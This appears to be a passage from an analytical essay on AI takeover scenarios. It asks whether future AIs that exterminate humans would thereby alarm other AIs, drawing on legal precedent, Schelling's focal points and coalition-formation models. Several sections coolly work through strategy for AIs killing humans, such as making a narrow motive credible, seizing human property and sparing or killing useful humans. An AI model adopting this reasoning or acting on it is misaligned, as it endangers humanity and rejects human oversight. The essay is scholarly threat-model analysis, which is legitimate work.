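Filan had the impression that even people who work on AI risk mostly eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian and that he would think about it.

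The fact that people in the field eat meat is a poor guide to how the C AIs would behave, because eating meat doesn't alarm anyone who can respond. If someone in the field stops eating meat, that will make almost no difference to what AIs do in 2100, and if she doesn't stop, no AI today will refuse to work for her. The C AIs would be dealing with A AIs that already existed, had seen the killing and could immediately ask for higher wages. Meat-eating does suggest that a vague fear of one's successors is a weak motive. So if the C AIs held back, it would probably be because of how the A AIs were likely to react.

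Weak humans generally don't feel threatened when strong ones kill animals. A frail pensioner lives among people who kill vast numbers of animals because they taste good and can't fight back. He can't fight back either, but he doesn't conclude that the strong kill the weak and that he will be next. He thinks of the butcher as someone who kills pigs. This is probably the best evidence from cases involving animals that a killing need not frighten every weak onlooker, and it fits the example of the hen in the barn well.

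How far this applies to AIs depends on why the pensioner feels safe. One reason is that he will never turn into a pig, just as an A AI will never turn into a human. He may also have a family who love him, which an A AI may not. But he also knows that people have always eaten animals and that most have not gone on to eat other people. The first AIs to watch the killing of humans would have no such record and would have to guess where the killing would stop.

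Pigs do not draw pensions from the same fund as people. But suppose a pension fund stopped paying retired miners because they no longer contributed anything. A retired nurse in the same fund might wonder whether the trustees would stop paying her too, even if she had no fear of becoming a miner. Humans in 2100 would be more like the miners than the pigs in this respect, because their income would depend on the same property law as a retired AI's savings.

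The A AI should care much less about how stupid humans look to a C AI than about why the C AIs left humans out. The gap between humans and the C AIs matters to it only for comparison with the gap between the C AIs and itself. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their view with a hen, which no farmer will ever become, but several of the reasons they give concern ability: humans think slowly, pose little threat, and could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one if asked to help build an AI to represent everybody's interests. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that there may be a natural cluster of minds able to detect such frauds, and that humanity is almost certainly outside it. An A AI inside that cluster could feel safe for now, but it would have less reason to if later AIs could build frauds that it couldn't detect.

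The same problem came up when Filan and Assadi discussed how AIs might learn to cooperate in ways that humans couldn't join, much as ants can't join a company. Filan thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans had already found every big advance in coordination. Assadi answered that some AIs would probably miss the next advance too and still be useful for other things. Filan accepted that Assadi's argument would be stronger if AIs expected further advances, and he thought it just as unlikely that exactly one was left. If the C AIs excluded everyone who missed the latest advance, they would show any AI that might miss the next one that it could be excluded too. But the advances would presumably run out one day. AIs that had all of them would then no longer have to fear being left behind, and Assadi would have to rely on the trouble that the other AIs could still cause.

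The comparison with animals is therefore strongest if AIs never really share a legal system with humans. That could happen because people refuse to give AIs any rights, or because progress is too fast for AIs to come to depend on human law. In either case, an AI watching humans die would have little reason to think anyone had broken a rule that protected it. If AIs had instead spent decades renting from humans, suing them and saving money under the same laws, the comparison would be a much worse guide to what an AI would conclude.

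## Which description of the act others would generalise from

When the pension fund stops paying the miners, the retired nurse has to work out what the trustees had against them. Perhaps they wanted to be rid of miners, or of people who no longer pay in, or of anyone who couldn't afford a lawyer. All of these may describe the people who lost their pensions, but only the first certainly leaves her out. An A AI that sees the C AIs kill the humans has the same problem, with a longer list:

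- They killed humans. No AI is human, although an upload, being a copy of a human mind, might have to argue about it.
- They killed living organisms. This adds animals and plants but still no AI, unless someone has built AIs out of living cells.
- They killed their makers. Any AI that builds another AI is a maker, so this will cover the C AIs themselves once they have built some D AIs.
- They killed the obsolete. This will cover the A AIs when later models take their jobs, then the B AIs, and then the C AIs if progress goes on long enough.
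- They killed the weak. This covers the A AIs already, even those still in work.
- They killed owners of property. This covers every AI with savings, and the C AIs most of all if they have just taken the humans' land and companies. An AI that owns nothing can relax.

The descriptions "killing humans" and "killing living organisms" do not cover AIs. Those that do, such as "killing the weak" and "killing one's makers", threaten different AIs, and this affects who would hold back. If the A AIs think that the C AIs kill the weak, the C AIs need to care only if the A AIs can make trouble. But a C AI that expects the next generation of AIs to kill their makers has reason to worry whatever the A AIs do.

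### Killing one's makers

The C AIs would presumably like the D AIs to believe that AIs should leave their makers alone. But the killing of the humans is evidence about the C AIs, and the danger to the C AIs as makers would come from the D AIs. The D AIs might follow the example because they resemble the C AIs, or because everyone around them treats killing one's makers as normal. C AIs that trusted their own engineering would not expect this. That trust could be misplaced, since humans had also hoped to build AIs that would leave them alone, but a C AI could reasonably think itself a better engineer than the humans were.

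The description matters more if the C AIs expect to meet AIs from other planets, as Turchin suggested they might. An alien AI would never have seen a human, so the word "human" would mean little to it. But it would have had makers, and may still be loyal to them. It could therefore class the killing of humans as the killing of makers, and treat the C AIs as dangerous or deserving punishment.

But a distant AI would have trouble checking how the humans were doing. The C AIs could kill them and send out faked recordings, or keep a few thousand alive in conditions that nobody would choose. And if keeping humans well takes as few resources as Turchin thinks, doing so is weak evidence of how the C AIs would treat a partner when more was at stake. The alien AI might also think of humans much as humans thought of the bees they kept, and so not ask about them.

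### Why the facts do not settle it

Philosophers call the A AI's difficulty the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die this year. Smokers his age die at a higher rate than average and marathon runners at a lower one, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. The A AI can also classify itself in more than one way. If the C AIs have had many chances to kill AIs and have taken none, the A AI's risk as an AI looks like zero. But they killed the one large group they have met that lived on its savings, so the A AI's risk as a future pensioner looks like 100 percent.

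The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For an AI that lives on savings, the narrower class would be retired AIs, but there may be hardly any yet. The risk given that it is an AI and the risk given that it lives on savings don't contradict each other, but it still has to decide which to act on.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for anyone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its groupings against what happens to those customers, but the A AI has only one extermination to learn from.

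The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) asked why some descriptions support a generalisation and others don't. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is a reason to think other pieces will, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are too. The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the terms. Goodman answered that we rely on terms that have often been used in earlier predictions, which he called entrenched. This rules out contrived terms such as "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but we don't expect emeralds first examined after that date to be blue.

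An A AI can dismiss a description like "human until 2110, and an A AI after that" for the same reason, even though it fits the killing fully. Entrenchment is less help in choosing between the serious candidates, "foreign" and "weak", because people have long used both to predict who will get hurt, and AIs that learned from human writing will have picked up both habits.

In his 1987 article *Precedent*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer similarly argued that courts need rules of relevance, which settle beforehand which similarities between cases count. Stevens (2016), a doctoral thesis on reasoning from precedent, illustrates this with a restaurant owner who throws out a miniature schnauzer and tells a waiter to do the same in future. Later a customer comes in with a caged bird. The waiter can't tell from the first case alone whether to throw out the bird, because the owner may have objected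 to schnauzers, dogs, pets, animals or noise. He needs rules of relevance to decide. These rules come from ordinary language, social habits and existing legal categories, so they vary between societies. The bird has to go if people think of dogs and birds simply as pets, but in a society where birds are holy and dogs are dirty, nobody would think of comparing them.

Schauer later argued in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so a judge who follows a precedent is deciding to treat two cases as alike. One of his examples is Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented when the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives. Eight years later, in *Roe v. Wade*, Stewart accepted that ruling as a precedent for abortion, although abortion and contraception plainly differ.

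If Schauer is right, a lot depends on how AIs already classify humans and each other when the killing happens. Suppose that in 2099 every contract, court and land register classifies humans and AIs as owners, tenants and creditors, without recording which are human. AIs will then be used to thinking of a human landlord as a landlord. If humans and AIs instead have separate registers and courts, the obvious description of the landlord will be "human". So separate laws for humans, which people might want as a protection, could make it easier to kill humans without alarming other AIs.

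Stewart could choose how to class abortion, but the A AI has to predict how others will class the humans. Whose classification matters depends on how the precedent works. As evidence about the C AIs, the killing matters only as far as it reveals their own reasons. If it shifts the focal point, the relevant description is the one most AIs expect most other AIs to use. If some D AIs want to cite the killing as an argument, they need a description their listeners will accept.

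### How courts distinguish an earlier case

Courts have an established way to stop a precedent from spreading, called distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property he holds for someone else. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may distinguish the earlier case and let this recipient keep the property because she relied on the gift. The new ruling must include every factor in the old one and add at least one more, and it must still give the same result in the first case.

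Suppose the D AIs cite the killing of the humans as a precedent when they ask the B AIs to let them kill the A AIs. The B AIs can reply that the A AIs are weak, idle and rich, as the humans were, but are also AIs. This reply keeps the old factors, adds one, and doesn't imply that killing the humans was a mistake. Because no human was an AI, the B AIs could draw the same distinction in every later case.

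They would be even freer than a court. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, contrasts binding precedent with argument by analogy. Unless AIs have courts that bind them even to decisions they disagree with, the D AIs can offer only an analogy, which the B AIs can reject.

That freedom would protect the A AIs only for as long as the B AIs wanted to distinguish the humans' case, because nothing about that case would force them to. Stevens describes Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin's view that distinguishing a case amounts to replacing the old rule. If the restaurant's rule is to throw out dogs and somebody adds "unless it is a guide dog", the restaurant has a new rule. By the same reasoning, AIs that exempt idle AIs from "idle owners may be killed" have made a new rule, and ten years later they could make another.

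*Do precedents create rules?* argues that a court decides on the balance of reasons in the case before it, and that later courts have to assume it got the balance right rather than follow a rule. The B AIs would then have to assume that the reasons for killing the humans, such as the value of their land, outweighed the reasons against. The A AIs' computers might be worth taking too. Judges are also expected to say why a difference between cases matters, so if nobody had counted a human's wish to go on living as a reason against killing, the B AIs would need to explain why they should count an A AI's wish to keep running.

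### Lincoln's test

In a private note from about 1854, Abraham Lincoln considered the grounds on which one man might claim a right to enslave another, and argued that each could also justify enslaving the man who used it. If the ground is colour, so that the lighter may enslave the darker, the slaveholder should be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin. If it is intellect, he should be a slave to the first man he meets who is cleverer. If it is self-interest, anyone with an interest in enslaving him may do so.

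Most reasons a C AI could give for killing humans would also justify killing the C AI. If it killed them because they were slow, a faster AI may kill it for the same reason. If it killed them for what they owned, somebody will want what it owns. But "they were human" can't be turned against it in this way. Lincoln argued that if colour or intellect justified slavery, a slaveholder could be enslaved by anyone with lighter skin or a better intellect. That argument depends on colour and intellect being matters of degree, whereas no future AI will make a C AI look human by comparison.

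Slaveholders could have given Lincoln a similar answer. He treated colour as a matter of shade, but they could have said that they meant African descent, which would not have justified a fairer-skinned stranger in enslaving them. So Lincoln's argument may do little against a fixed line that people already use.

The precedent argument is stronger when someone asks why the C AIs drew the line at humans. If they answer that humans are slow and useless, they are again ranking others by ability and usefulness. They could instead say that humans were a different kind of thing from themselves, but the D AIs may one day be able to say the same about the C AIs. Unlike "human", the description "different from us" can cover any AI the speaker wants it to.

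Lincoln asked what a slaveholder could justify, but AIs might not care about justifying anything. His test therefore matters most where some AIs have to win over others. An AI trying to predict what the killers will do next should pay more attention to what they wanted from the killing than to what they could justify.

### What the killers wanted

Courts rarely look into the real reasons for an earlier court's decision. Barzun observes in *Impeaching Precedent* that courts and scholars have hardly asked whether improper motives or political pressure should reduce a precedent's weight. Frightened onlookers would ask about motive immediately. Suppose a man shoots his neighbour's dog. If the dog was attacking his sheep, the woman across the road needn't worry about her cat. If he enjoys shooting animals, she should keep the cat indoors. The act is the same in both cases, but the difference between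 a dog and a cat matters only in the first.

AIs that are indifferent to humans might kill them for their resources, a reason that also applies to anyone else with resources. If they killed for safety instead, as Filan expects of early AIs, the reason would extend to anyone able to build a rival, which fits a capable AI better than a human. AIs that killed humans out of hatred would alarm a retired AI less, because hatred of humans doesn't threaten it.

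Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the C AIs have bargains with other AIs and none with humans. An AI that wants resources or safety could still have good reason to kill humans but not other AIs. This does make a narrow motive more likely, at least while the other AIs have something to bargain with.

To see how much the motive matters, suppose an older AI, such as an A AI, considers three possibilities before the act. It sees a 60 percent chance that the C AIs would kill no group, a 25 percent chance that they would kill only non-AIs, and a 15 percent chance that they would kill anyone weak and useless. The C AIs then kill the humans, which rules out the first possibility. The other two had a combined 40 percent, so the probability of the broad motive (the third possibility) rises from 15 percent to 15/40, or 37.5 percent. If the broad motive had started at 2 percent and the narrow one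 at 38, it would have risen only to 2/40, or 5 percent.

If the broad motive starts with probability *b* and the narrow one with *n*, the killing raises the probability of the broad motive to *b*/(*n* + *b*). This multiplies *b* by 2.5 in both examples, but it adds 22.5 percentage points in the first and 3 in the second. The A AI learns from the killing only that the C AIs were not harmless. It doesn't learn which of the two motives they have, so the odds of narrow to broad stay at 5 to 3 in the first example and 19 to 1 in the second.

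Some transfer occurs unless the A AI had already ruled out the broad motive or had been certain all along that the humans would die. How much occurs depends mostly on how likely the broad motive seemed at the start, relative to the narrow one. For Hanson and Assadi to be right, it must have been a serious possibility, while for Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, it must have been remote. Even a 5 percent chance might be enough to cause trouble, though, just as people would move their savings if they thought there was a 5 percent chance that their bank would take them.

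The C AIs would care about how much more frightened the A AI will be if they kill the humans than if they don't. Suppose they openly pass up an easy chance to kill them, and the A AI takes this to rule out both motives. Its estimate of the broad motive then falls from 15 percent to zero, whereas killing the humans would have raised it to 37.5 percent. The choice therefore makes a difference of 37.5 points, which is more than the 22.5-point rise from killing alone. In practice the A AI might suspect that the C AIs were waiting for a better moment, so sparing the humans would reassure it less than this.

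The starting odds should depend partly on how the C AIs have treated AIs that are already useless. If thousands of retired AIs have lived on their savings for thirty years, the broad motive looks less likely. But humans may have helped run the courts throughout, and the C AIs may have left retired AIs alone because of those courts, so this good behaviour is weaker evidence about what the C AIs will do once the humans are dead.

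The details of the killing would also help where the descriptions predict different behaviour. If the C AIs leave the whales alone, they probably weren't targeting living organisms in general. If they kill humans who own nothing, they can't have been targeting only owners. Suppose the C AIs spare the few humans who still do useful work. If AIs with the narrow motive would do this one time in ten, and AIs with the broad motive nine times in ten, the A AI's probability for the broad motive rises from 37.5 percent to 84 percent. So C AIs that wanted to reassure the weaker AIs would do better to kill the useful humans as well.

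### Whether the killers could announce a narrow motive

The C AIs could say that they only meant to kill humans. But C AIs with the broad motive would say the same, at least until they were ready to act against the A AIs, so the statement alone would not change the A AI's estimate of 37.5 percent.

Unless the A AIs could inspect the C AIs' minds to check their intentions, they would believe the C AIs only if the C AIs did something that AIs with the broad motive would be reluctant to do. For example, the C AIs could give the A AIs sole control of the machines they run on and the means to defend them. Suppose AIs with the narrow motive would always do this, and AIs with the broad motive would do it only one time in five. The A AIs' estimate would then fall from 37.5 percent to about 11 percent, below the initial 15 percent. So the C AIs could in principle kill the humans and leave the A AIs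 less worried than before. But they would be giving up much of their power over the A AIs, and even some C AIs with the narrow motive might be unwilling to do that.

Even sincere C AIs can speak only for themselves, and an A AI may spend most of its retirement among D AIs that don't exist yet. The announcement could still help as a focal point, like McAdams's one-way sign, whatever the AIs believe about the C AIs' motives. But the sign works because all drivers want to avoid a collision, and some D AIs might lose nothing from a conflict with an A AI.

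## How narrow a protective rule can be and still protect

Suppose the twenty households on a street agree to come out and help whenever a burglar alarm rings. After a quarrel, nineteen of them drop the household at number 7. They have lost a defender, though this hardly matters if the man who lives there is too frail to help. The rule is also less clear, because anyone who hears an alarm now has to work out whose it is before responding. And the family at number 12, who have quarrels of their own, may wonder whether the others will drop them next.

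AIs that stopped protecting humans could lose the same things, though the greatest loss would probably be trust in the rule. The humans of 2100 could do little to defend anyone against the C AIs, and "leave AIs alone" is almost as clear as "leave everyone alone", except for borderline beings such as uploads.

The trust a rule needs depends on what a member loses by being the only one to keep it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a game in which two sides each choose between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

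Two AIs deciding whether to leave each other's computers alone might face similar payoffs. If each was 90 percent sure the other would keep to this rule, and the killing of the humans lowered that to 70 percent, both would still keep to it. If the killing lowered their confidence from 60 percent to 40 percent, neither would keep to it.

### Why limits settle at differences of kind

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who can't negotiate still manage to limit their wars. He gave people a map and told each to imagine commanding one of two opposing forces. Each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy, without talking to the other commander. Both commanders wanted as much land as possible, but they would fight if their lines overlapped or left much of a gap. Of the 43 people, 28 drew their line exactly along the river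 on the map, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

Schelling thought the river would have a similar pull if the commanders could talk, because a position is easier to hold if its defender can ask, "If not here, where?" When troops retreat to a river, both sides can expect them to stop there. If they retreat further, neither side can tell where they will make a stand. Likewise, a negotiator who comes down from 60 percent to 50 can hold there, but one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding.

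Neither side used poison gas in the Second World War, and Schelling doubted that they could have settled on any other limit on its use without communicating. "No gas" is a simple rule, but allowing some would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He concluded that unspoken limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree.

A rule protecting only capable AIs would have no obvious cutoff. If the C AIs promise to spare any AI that scores at least 70 on some test, the AIs that score 72 will wonder why the pass mark shouldn't be 75. The line between humans and AIs is clearer. AIs that retreat from "leave everyone alone" to "leave AIs alone" have an obvious place to stop, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

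A limit can also hold without marking a deep difference. Schelling pointed out that the land a hundred miles north of the Soviet border with Iran was much like the land a hundred miles south of it, but crossing that border would still have changed a war. AIs could similarly stop at the line between themselves and humans without a theory of why it matters, as long as each expected the others to stop there.

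But Schelling also gives the A AIs a reason to worry. He thought enemies keep to limits partly because they may not find new ones in time if they break the old ones. Breaking one limit can also weaken the rest, by showing that nobody can take them for granted. He expected that if a country used nuclear weapons in one limited war, the main inhibition against using them in the next would disappear. An A AI that had relied on a rule against killing anybody would now have to rely on a new rule that its neighbours had adopted just after breaking the old one.

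The comparison with nuclear weapons probably overstates this danger. Bombs come in every size, so a country that has used a small one has no obvious place to stop, whereas AIs that have killed the humans can stop at the line between humans and AIs. That stopping place would be less obvious if there were also sharp divisions among the AIs. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house as a meeting place all met, while the four who chose crossroads all picked different ones. If half the AIs ran on one kind of chip and half on another, the human-AI line would no longer be the only obvious place to stop, and an AI might worry about which side of the next line it was on.

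### Lines that move

A rule can be clear about whom it protects and still offer little safety. For example, an AI either has a job or doesn't, but a rule protecting only working AIs would not reassure one that expects to be replaced.

An AI's build date never changes, so a rule protecting AIs built after 2080 draws a fixed line. But other AIs could replace that rule with one that protects only AIs built after 2090. The line between humans and AIs is also fixed, and it isn't a point on a scale, so there is no next point to which someone could propose moving it. A line based on ability is unsafe in both respects, because AIs can fall behind the standard and other AIs can raise it.

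A rule that can be narrowed once is also easier to narrow again, because each change can alter the values of whoever decides on the next. The essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives the example of Gandhi being offered a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He might sensibly decide to take five and stop. But after five pills he minds murder a little less than he did when he made that decision, so he may take a sixth, and if he keeps going he ends up killing everyone in sight.

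A group can also narrow whom it protects even if nobody's values change. Suppose 100 AIs, ranked by ability, vote repeatedly on whether to remove the least capable tenth. Each votes yes unless it is in the bottom third. The AI ranked fiftieth from the bottom supports the first three cuts. By the fourth vote, 73 AIs are left and it is twenty-third from the bottom. It votes no, but the cut passes 49 to 24.

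If that AI had looked ahead, it would have opposed the first cut, and so would many others that were safe at the time.

### When removing one group endangers the rest

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models what happens when everyone looks ahead like this but nobody can make a binding promise. Each member of a society has a fixed amount of power. In the majority version of the model, any group with more than half the total power can remove everyone else. The survivors then face the same choice. Each member wants to survive, and prefers the other survivors to have less total power because that makes the member's own share larger.

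A group is stable, or "self-enforcing", if no subgroup with most of the power could remove the rest and itself be stable. A single member is stable. A pair is unstable unless the two are exactly equal, because the stronger can remove the weaker. A group of three is stable if no member has more power than the other two combined. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of them would refuse to help because the stronger could then remove it.

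Suppose humans have 3 units of power and two AIs, Eight and Ten, have 8 and 10. Together the AIs have 18 of the 21 units and could easily remove the humans. But Ten would then outweigh Eight and remove it too, so Eight refuses. Ten can't act alone, because Eight and the humans together have 11. Eight and the humans could remove Ten, but Eight would then remove the humans, so the humans refuse. All three therefore survive. The humans are far weaker than either AI, but they are safe because Eight needs them to counter Ten. If their power fell below 2, Ten would outweigh everyone else combined and could remove both.

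Now suppose humans have power 1 and there are three AIs: Six, Eight and Ten. The AIs have 24 of the 25 units of power and remove the humans. Ten then faces a combined 14 from Six and Eight, so it can't remove them both. It could remove one with the other's help, but the other refuses because it would be next. The AIs stop there. They have followed a rule that protects only AIs, and each is as safe as before.

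Removing a group therefore endangers the others only if that group was helping to maintain a balance of power. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives a human example. A country has 51 small religions, each with 1 percent of the population, and the other 49 percent are atheists who hate religion. A Zoroastrian who dislikes the Taoists, Sikhs and Jains lets the government ban all three. The remaining religions now have 48 percent and can no longer outvote the atheists. If only 20 percent of the country had been hostile and nobody else had cared either way, the bans would not have put the Zoroastrian in this danger.

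A little more power can completely change the humans' position. If they had 3 units instead of 1 in the case with three AIs, Six and Eight would do best to join them and remove Ten. Together they would have 17 units to Ten's 10, and none of them could then outweigh the other two. Six and Eight would each have a larger share than if they had removed the humans and kept Ten.

The number of AIs also matters, but more AIs do not always make humans safer. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that when everyone has nearly equal power, only groups of certain sizes are stable: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. If humans counted as one party and had nearly the same power as each of six AIs, the AIs could remove the humans, but three of the six would then remove the other three. The AIs therefore have reason to hold back. With a seventh AI, there would be eight parties, and a group of seven could remove the remaining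 one and then be stable. But humans who could not stop the C AIs would not have nearly equal power, so the case in which they have power 1 is probably a better guide to 2100.

### A much stronger newcomer

Suppose a newcomer with power 30 arrives after Six, Eight and Ten have removed the humans. Its power exceeds their combined 24, so it can remove all three. Sparing the humans would not have helped, because their 1 unit would have raised the total only to 25. The humans would have made a difference only if the newcomer's power had been between 24 and 25.

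If the humans had kept 7 units, though, the older parties would have had 31 in total. The newcomer could not then remove all of them, and none of them would help it remove another, because it would outweigh whoever was left. The four older parties could together remove the newcomer, but Ten would refuse to help, since the other three could then safely turn on Ten, so all five would survive. AIs that foresaw a newcomer might therefore have a reason to keep humans who would otherwise be useless to them, but only if the humans were strong enough to change the outcome.

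Once a newcomer has 30 units and everyone else has a combined 24, no rule can stop it in this model, because a rule is backed only by the units of the members who will defend it. The others would have to act earlier. When the newcomer had 20 units, Six, Eight and Ten could have removed it and still trusted each other afterwards.

Goldstein considers expected shifts in power a major cause of war, because a declining side can't trust a rising one to keep a bargain and may prefer to fight while it can still win. For example, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could build nuclear weapons. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because the two sides have less chance to adjust their bargain. An AI that went from 5 units to 30 in a single upgrade might give the others no time to react.

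AIs could instead agree not to build anything that strong. Goldstein proposes that humans cap improvements in AI capabilities, and AIs that feared a newcomer might want a cap too. But a limit of 20 units is a matter of degree, so somebody would soon ask to raise it to 21. A ban on new AIs would be clearer, though the existing AIs would lose any useful work the new ones would have done. A newcomer that was already stronger than all of them might still keep the protective rule if it wanted to trade with them or expected a stronger newcomer to arrive later.

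### What the model leaves out

Everyone in the model already knows everyone else's power and aims, so a killing can't reveal anything new about the killers, as it might among real AIs. The model therefore shows that any alarm over killing humans would have to come from something other than the loss of the humans' power, not that there would be no alarm.

The model also leaves out reputation and binding promises. In the case with two AIs, Eight protects the humans only because it can't trust Ten. Eight might help Ten remove the humans if Ten had kept its word for fifty years, or could make itself unable to harm Eight. More trust among AIs could therefore make humans less safe, unless killing humans would destroy that trust.

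The damage from fighting can work the same way. Suppose Eight could wreck half of what Ten owned before losing to it. Ten might then leave Eight alone even if the humans were gone, so Eight could safely help remove them. The threat of damage would protect the humans only if they could do serious damage themselves.

Some AIs might also value keeping rules for its own sake, and they would spare the humans even when nobody needed them. That would be a reason for hope, but a different one from an AI's fear that it would be next.

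The most important omission here may be that power in the model never changes hands. The humans of 2100 have little force, but they own land and companies that could make an AI stronger. If Ten took enough of their property to raise its power from 10 units to 15, it would outweigh Six and Eight together. Six and Eight might therefore prefer that the humans keep the property, even though the humans couldn't defend it, because neither AI wants a rival to have it.

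Weak humans could thus maintain the balance of power among the AIs just by owning things. This seems to be the best reason in the model for AIs to spare humans who can't fight. That reason fails if the AIs can agree on how to divide the humans' property and trust each other to keep to the agreement. If Six, Eight and Ten took shares in proportion to the power they already had, none of them would gain power relative to the others.

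### Whether a rule for everyone is easiest to agree on

According to *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, people have mostly solved this problem by agreeing to defend everyone, including people they disapprove of. Agreeing on exceptions is harder because each person would choose different ones. With ten kinds of AI and one group of humans, there are 2,047 combinations of groups that a rule could protect. Only one includes all eleven, and choosing it requires no argument about which groups to leave out.

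If AIs inherited human law, a rule protecting everyone would also be the one already in force. Schelling tested whether people keep to an existing arrangement by giving one player a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Without consulting each other, the first could erase the X and the second could add one. They won money only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X, and whoever held it got the larger prize. Eighteen of the 22 players with the X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left them blank, although this meant accepting the smaller prize. AIs that could not safely discuss killing humans might similarly keep to the existing rule, even if most of them would prefer another.

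But "protect all AIs" stands out among the 2,047 rules almost as much as "protect everyone" does, and AIs that killed the humans would have more to share among themselves. AIs could also agree on a narrower rule by discussing it, and narrower rules can be stable. *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* observes that American law makes many exceptions to free speech, and that adding or removing one for Holocaust denial doesn't seem to make much difference.

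*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* makes a similar concession. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without people fearing that their own opinions would be banned next. The essay suggests that tradition protects such an exception, or that the exception is so obvious that everyone it doesn't target can accept it without worrying. One reader disagreed and thought that restrictions aimed at right-wing extremists were spreading in many countries. Even if that is right, extremism is a matter of degree, so the example is more relevant to lines that can shift gradually than to a line between humans and AIs.

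A rule that protects "everyone" still leaves out animals such as chickens and pigs, so AIs would have to decide who counted. They might find "all AIs" no harder to apply than "all AIs and humans, but not pigs".

Goldstein adds a reason to expect that rules covering both AIs and humans will be hard to agree on. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have less to offer in return for the same restraint. "Don't delete another AI's memory" would apply to all AIs in much the same way, but it has no exact human equivalent. He suggests creating more similarities, for example by giving AIs territory. In the case that Filan and Assadi discussed, humans and AIs both already own property, so "don't take what others own" could cover both and is probably the best candidate for an inclusive rule.

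The simplicity of the existing rule might not protect humans for long once an AI had openly proposed another. In one of Schelling's games, two players won prizes only if they chose the same letter. One player proposed the letter that would win her the biggest prize, and the referee then stopped the conversation before the other could answer. Eight of the nine people in the second role chose the proposed letter, because it was the only proposal either player had made. A C AI that publicly proposed "AIs only" might get its way for the same reason. But the old rule would remain an alternative, and Schelling thought a rival proposal could undo the effect by leaving people unsure which to follow.

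## Whether AIs would hold to a line between humans and AIs

If the AIs adopt that proposal and protect only AIs, they still have to agree on what counts as an AI. Suppose half of them think a copied human brain is an AI and the other half think it is a human. The first half will see killing the copies as killing AIs and will be alarmed, whether or not they are right about the copies.

Only some hard cases are dangerous in this way. A country that taxes fruit has to decide whether a tomato is a fruit, but the decision doesn't affect apple growers. Some cases at the edge of the human-AI line are similar, and only need a ruling that everyone hears about. Others blur the line, because the reasons used to decide them could also put ordinary AIs on the wrong side of it.

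### Copied brains and imitations

An upload is a copy of a human mind made from a brain scan, but it needs the same chips and electricity as an AI. AIs could count an unmodified upload as either a human or an AI. Counting uploads as human wouldn't change how ordinary AIs are classified, because they weren't made from brain scans.

Edited copies of human brains are harder to classify as human or AI. Suppose a firm copies an accountant's brain, speeds it up and replaces her memory with a database. After twenty changes like these, little of the accountant is left. Another firm takes the part of her brain that is good at spotting fraud and builds it into ten million AIs. If those count as slightly human, AIs have to decide how much human material an AI can contain and still be protected, and somebody can later move the line by lowering that limit.

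Killing uploads would also look different from killing people with bodies. A disease that killed everyone with a body could not infect an AI. To kill uploads, the C AIs would have to break into computers and delete running programs, which is what the A AIs are too.

The C AIs would also have to find the uploads. A company might train an AI on a dead woman's letters and recordings until it talks exactly as she did. Nobody copied her brain, so it is an AI by origin and easy to classify on that basis. But an upload of her might talk the same way. If a billion programs were running, a million of them uploads, and the C AIs had a test that classified 99 percent of programs correctly, they would find 990,000 uploads but also condemn about 10 million AIs, or about ten for every upload. The AIs that resemble people would presumably be misclassified most often.

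Good records of where each program came from would help tell uploads from AIs, but whoever kept the records could then decide who lived. Most AIs would probably prefer to spare uploads and protect all software. That rule is clear, because hardly anyone would mistake an AI for a biological creature. But it would let humans escape by becoming uploads while still owning the land and the companies. If the C AIs then killed them anyway, the other AIs would have good reason to think the C AIs were after property, whoever held it.

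The imitation of the dead woman becomes a serious problem only if AIs classify minds by what those minds are like. Today's language models (AI systems that produce text) learn largely from human writing, so they all resemble people to some extent. Assadi says the values of most leading models seem much closer to his own than the average human's do. If AIs classified minds by values or habits of thought, some AIs would be closer to humans than to other AIs.

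### Implants and shared companies

A woman with an AI implant was born human, so a rule based on origin counts her as human however much of her thinking the chip does. But killing her may also kill the AI in the chip. If the C AIs can move that AI to another computer first, they avoid this problem. If she and the chip have grown together so that neither can think without the other, the C AIs must either spare a human or kill an AI. They could make exceptions for a few such pairs, but if most humans had implants like hers, such exceptions would leave little of the line between humans and AIs.

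If a firm is owned by both humans and AIs, its share register shows which owners are human, so the AIs could cancel the human shares and leave the others alone. Debts that humans owe to AIs are harder to handle. Suppose a human landlord owns a building worth 100 and has borrowed 70 from an AI bank. If the AIs that seize the building cancel the loan, they gain 100 and the bank loses 70. If they honour the loan, they gain 30. AIs as a whole gain 30 either way, but they have to decide how to split the gains and losses among themselves.

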